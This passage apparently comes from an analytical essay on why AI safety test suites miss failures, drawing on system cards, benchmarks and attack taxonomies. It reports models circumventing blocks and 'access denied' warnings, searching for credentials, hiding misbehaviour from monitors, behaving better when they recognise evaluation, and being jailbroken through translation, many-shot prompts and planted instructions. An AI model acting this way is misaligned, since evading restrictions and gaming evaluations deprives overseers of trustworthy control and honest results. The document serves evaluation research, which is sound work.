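The Astra results provide some evidence for this. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had not used in training, and Astra still refused at high rates. OpenAI also wrote two tests of obedience to restrictions after training was complete. In one, a second model blocks an action the agent tried to take. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the agent meets a warning such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the warning in 64% of runs and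 Astra in 19%.

These were unfamiliar examples of failures that OpenAI already knew about. Image classifiers trained to resist tiny pixel changes also did well on new examples of that attack, but did worse than ordinary classifiers on images with heavy fog.

A fairer test would use a model trained before anyone knew about a class of attack. Claude 2.0 came close to this, and its ordinary safety training stopped many-shot jailbreaking when the prompt contained a few examples but not when it contained hundreds. Such cases are a biased sample, though, because nobody notices when a defence happens to stop an attack that hasn't been thought of yet, so only the failures get recorded. Defences probably generalise more often than the known attack classes suggest, but no published test shows how much more often.

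### Can developers add new classes after release?

Developers can add tests as new failures appear. OpenAI built the test with the planted shortcut after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident centred on extremely hard problems from the same hacking benchmark. OpenAI also began developing tests for unwanted communication between agents because of what it observed during the incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and introduced monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity.

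Gaikwad's experiment may be another example of the same process. In 2023, other researchers bypassed GPT-4's safety training 79% of the time by translating requests, so Gaikwad's 9.3% looks like progress. But the models and methods were different, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Adding tests later reduces the number of future victims but doesn't help the first ones. It also depends on somebody reporting the harm. Gaikwad points out that databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so developers are less likely to hear about problems that affect people outside English-speaking countries. And if a company has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

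### Failures foreseen but not tested

The last reply is that suites do have gaps, but lack of imagination is not the main cause. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) collected attacks on language models from 932 papers and sorted them into a grid of four attacker goals by six kinds of defence to get past. Three leading benchmarks together covered at most 6 of the 24 cells.

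The benchmarks covered at most 5 of the 19 cells that contained attacks from the papers, so leaving out the five empty cells hardly changes the result. Adding three more benchmarks still left one of the four goals, disrupting a service, untested. Researchers had already published attacks of this type, including one that made a model use 46 times as many tokens.

Iyer and colleagues also reasoned about what an attacker might try and listed 106 types of attack that none of the papers mentioned, such as instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. People can therefore imagine more attacks than they test. In recent years, only about 18% of newly reported attacks added something new to the classification. This percentage is approximate because a language model did most of the sorting, with 92% accuracy in a sample that people checked.

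This is the most convincing of the replies, and Gaikwad's result fits it well. Suites mostly test for failures that people have already imagined, but they also omit many of those. The omissions are much easier to fix, because a developer can translate a benchmark in an afternoon, whereas nobody knows how to schedule the discovery of a new attack class.

### What developers and expert reviewers acknowledge

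Developers now state some of these limits in their documents. Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI expanded its warning that finding no failures does not establish how the model will behave in other settings. The card also includes AISI's caution that its tests covered only "a small band of undesired behaviors".

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) made a similar correction to its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publishing it. It clarified that two sections covered risks from failures like those already identified in the model, "not all future alignment risks".

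Incidents have also changed developers' conclusions. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, as very low. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary, reports that Anthropic rated the risk from two later models as "low", a change the company attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

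Even a test for a failure already imagined can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, because the model may then behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found that, at the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

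More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report warns of an "evaluation gap" because benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. It also concludes that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct", according to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*.

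### Where the comparison with software is weak

Most of the evidence that tests miss unimagined failures comes from ordinary software and hardware. A program that lets a stranger log in has clearly failed, but a language model has no complete specification to check its behaviour against. Yu and colleagues argue that people can't write one in advance, because they work out which values matter most only when they face a concrete choice. Different groups also disagree about whether the same answer is harmful. So some of the failure types missing from tests are behaviours that people have seen but not yet decided to call failures, which makes a complete list even harder to write than for software.

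Models also change much faster than processors. Speculative execution stayed in Intel's chips for more than 20 years before Spectre became public, while developers often replace a leading model within months. Attackers have less time to study each model, but there is also less time to build a record of it surviving attacks. A new model can also be worse than its predecessor in ways that an overall improvement hides. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it searched for passwords and other credentials more often, and its reasoning gave monitors less evidence of misbehaviour. Replacing a model doesn't remove weaknesses that come from the general design, such as vulnerability to prompt injection.

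The most important difference from software is that retraining can change a model's behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. StackGuard stopped many buffer overflows but not format string attacks, because the two flaws had different causes. OpenAI penalised cheating in other tasks but did not train Astra on planted shortcuts like those in its hacking test, and Astra still did not use the ones in the test. A good result on listed failures can therefore be some evidence about unlisted ones, which is rarely true of software. Retraining can also do harm in the same way. Training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious in conversations unrelated to programming. After retraining a model to fix one failure, a developer can rerun all the old tests, but they won't reveal a change in behaviour that none of them covers.
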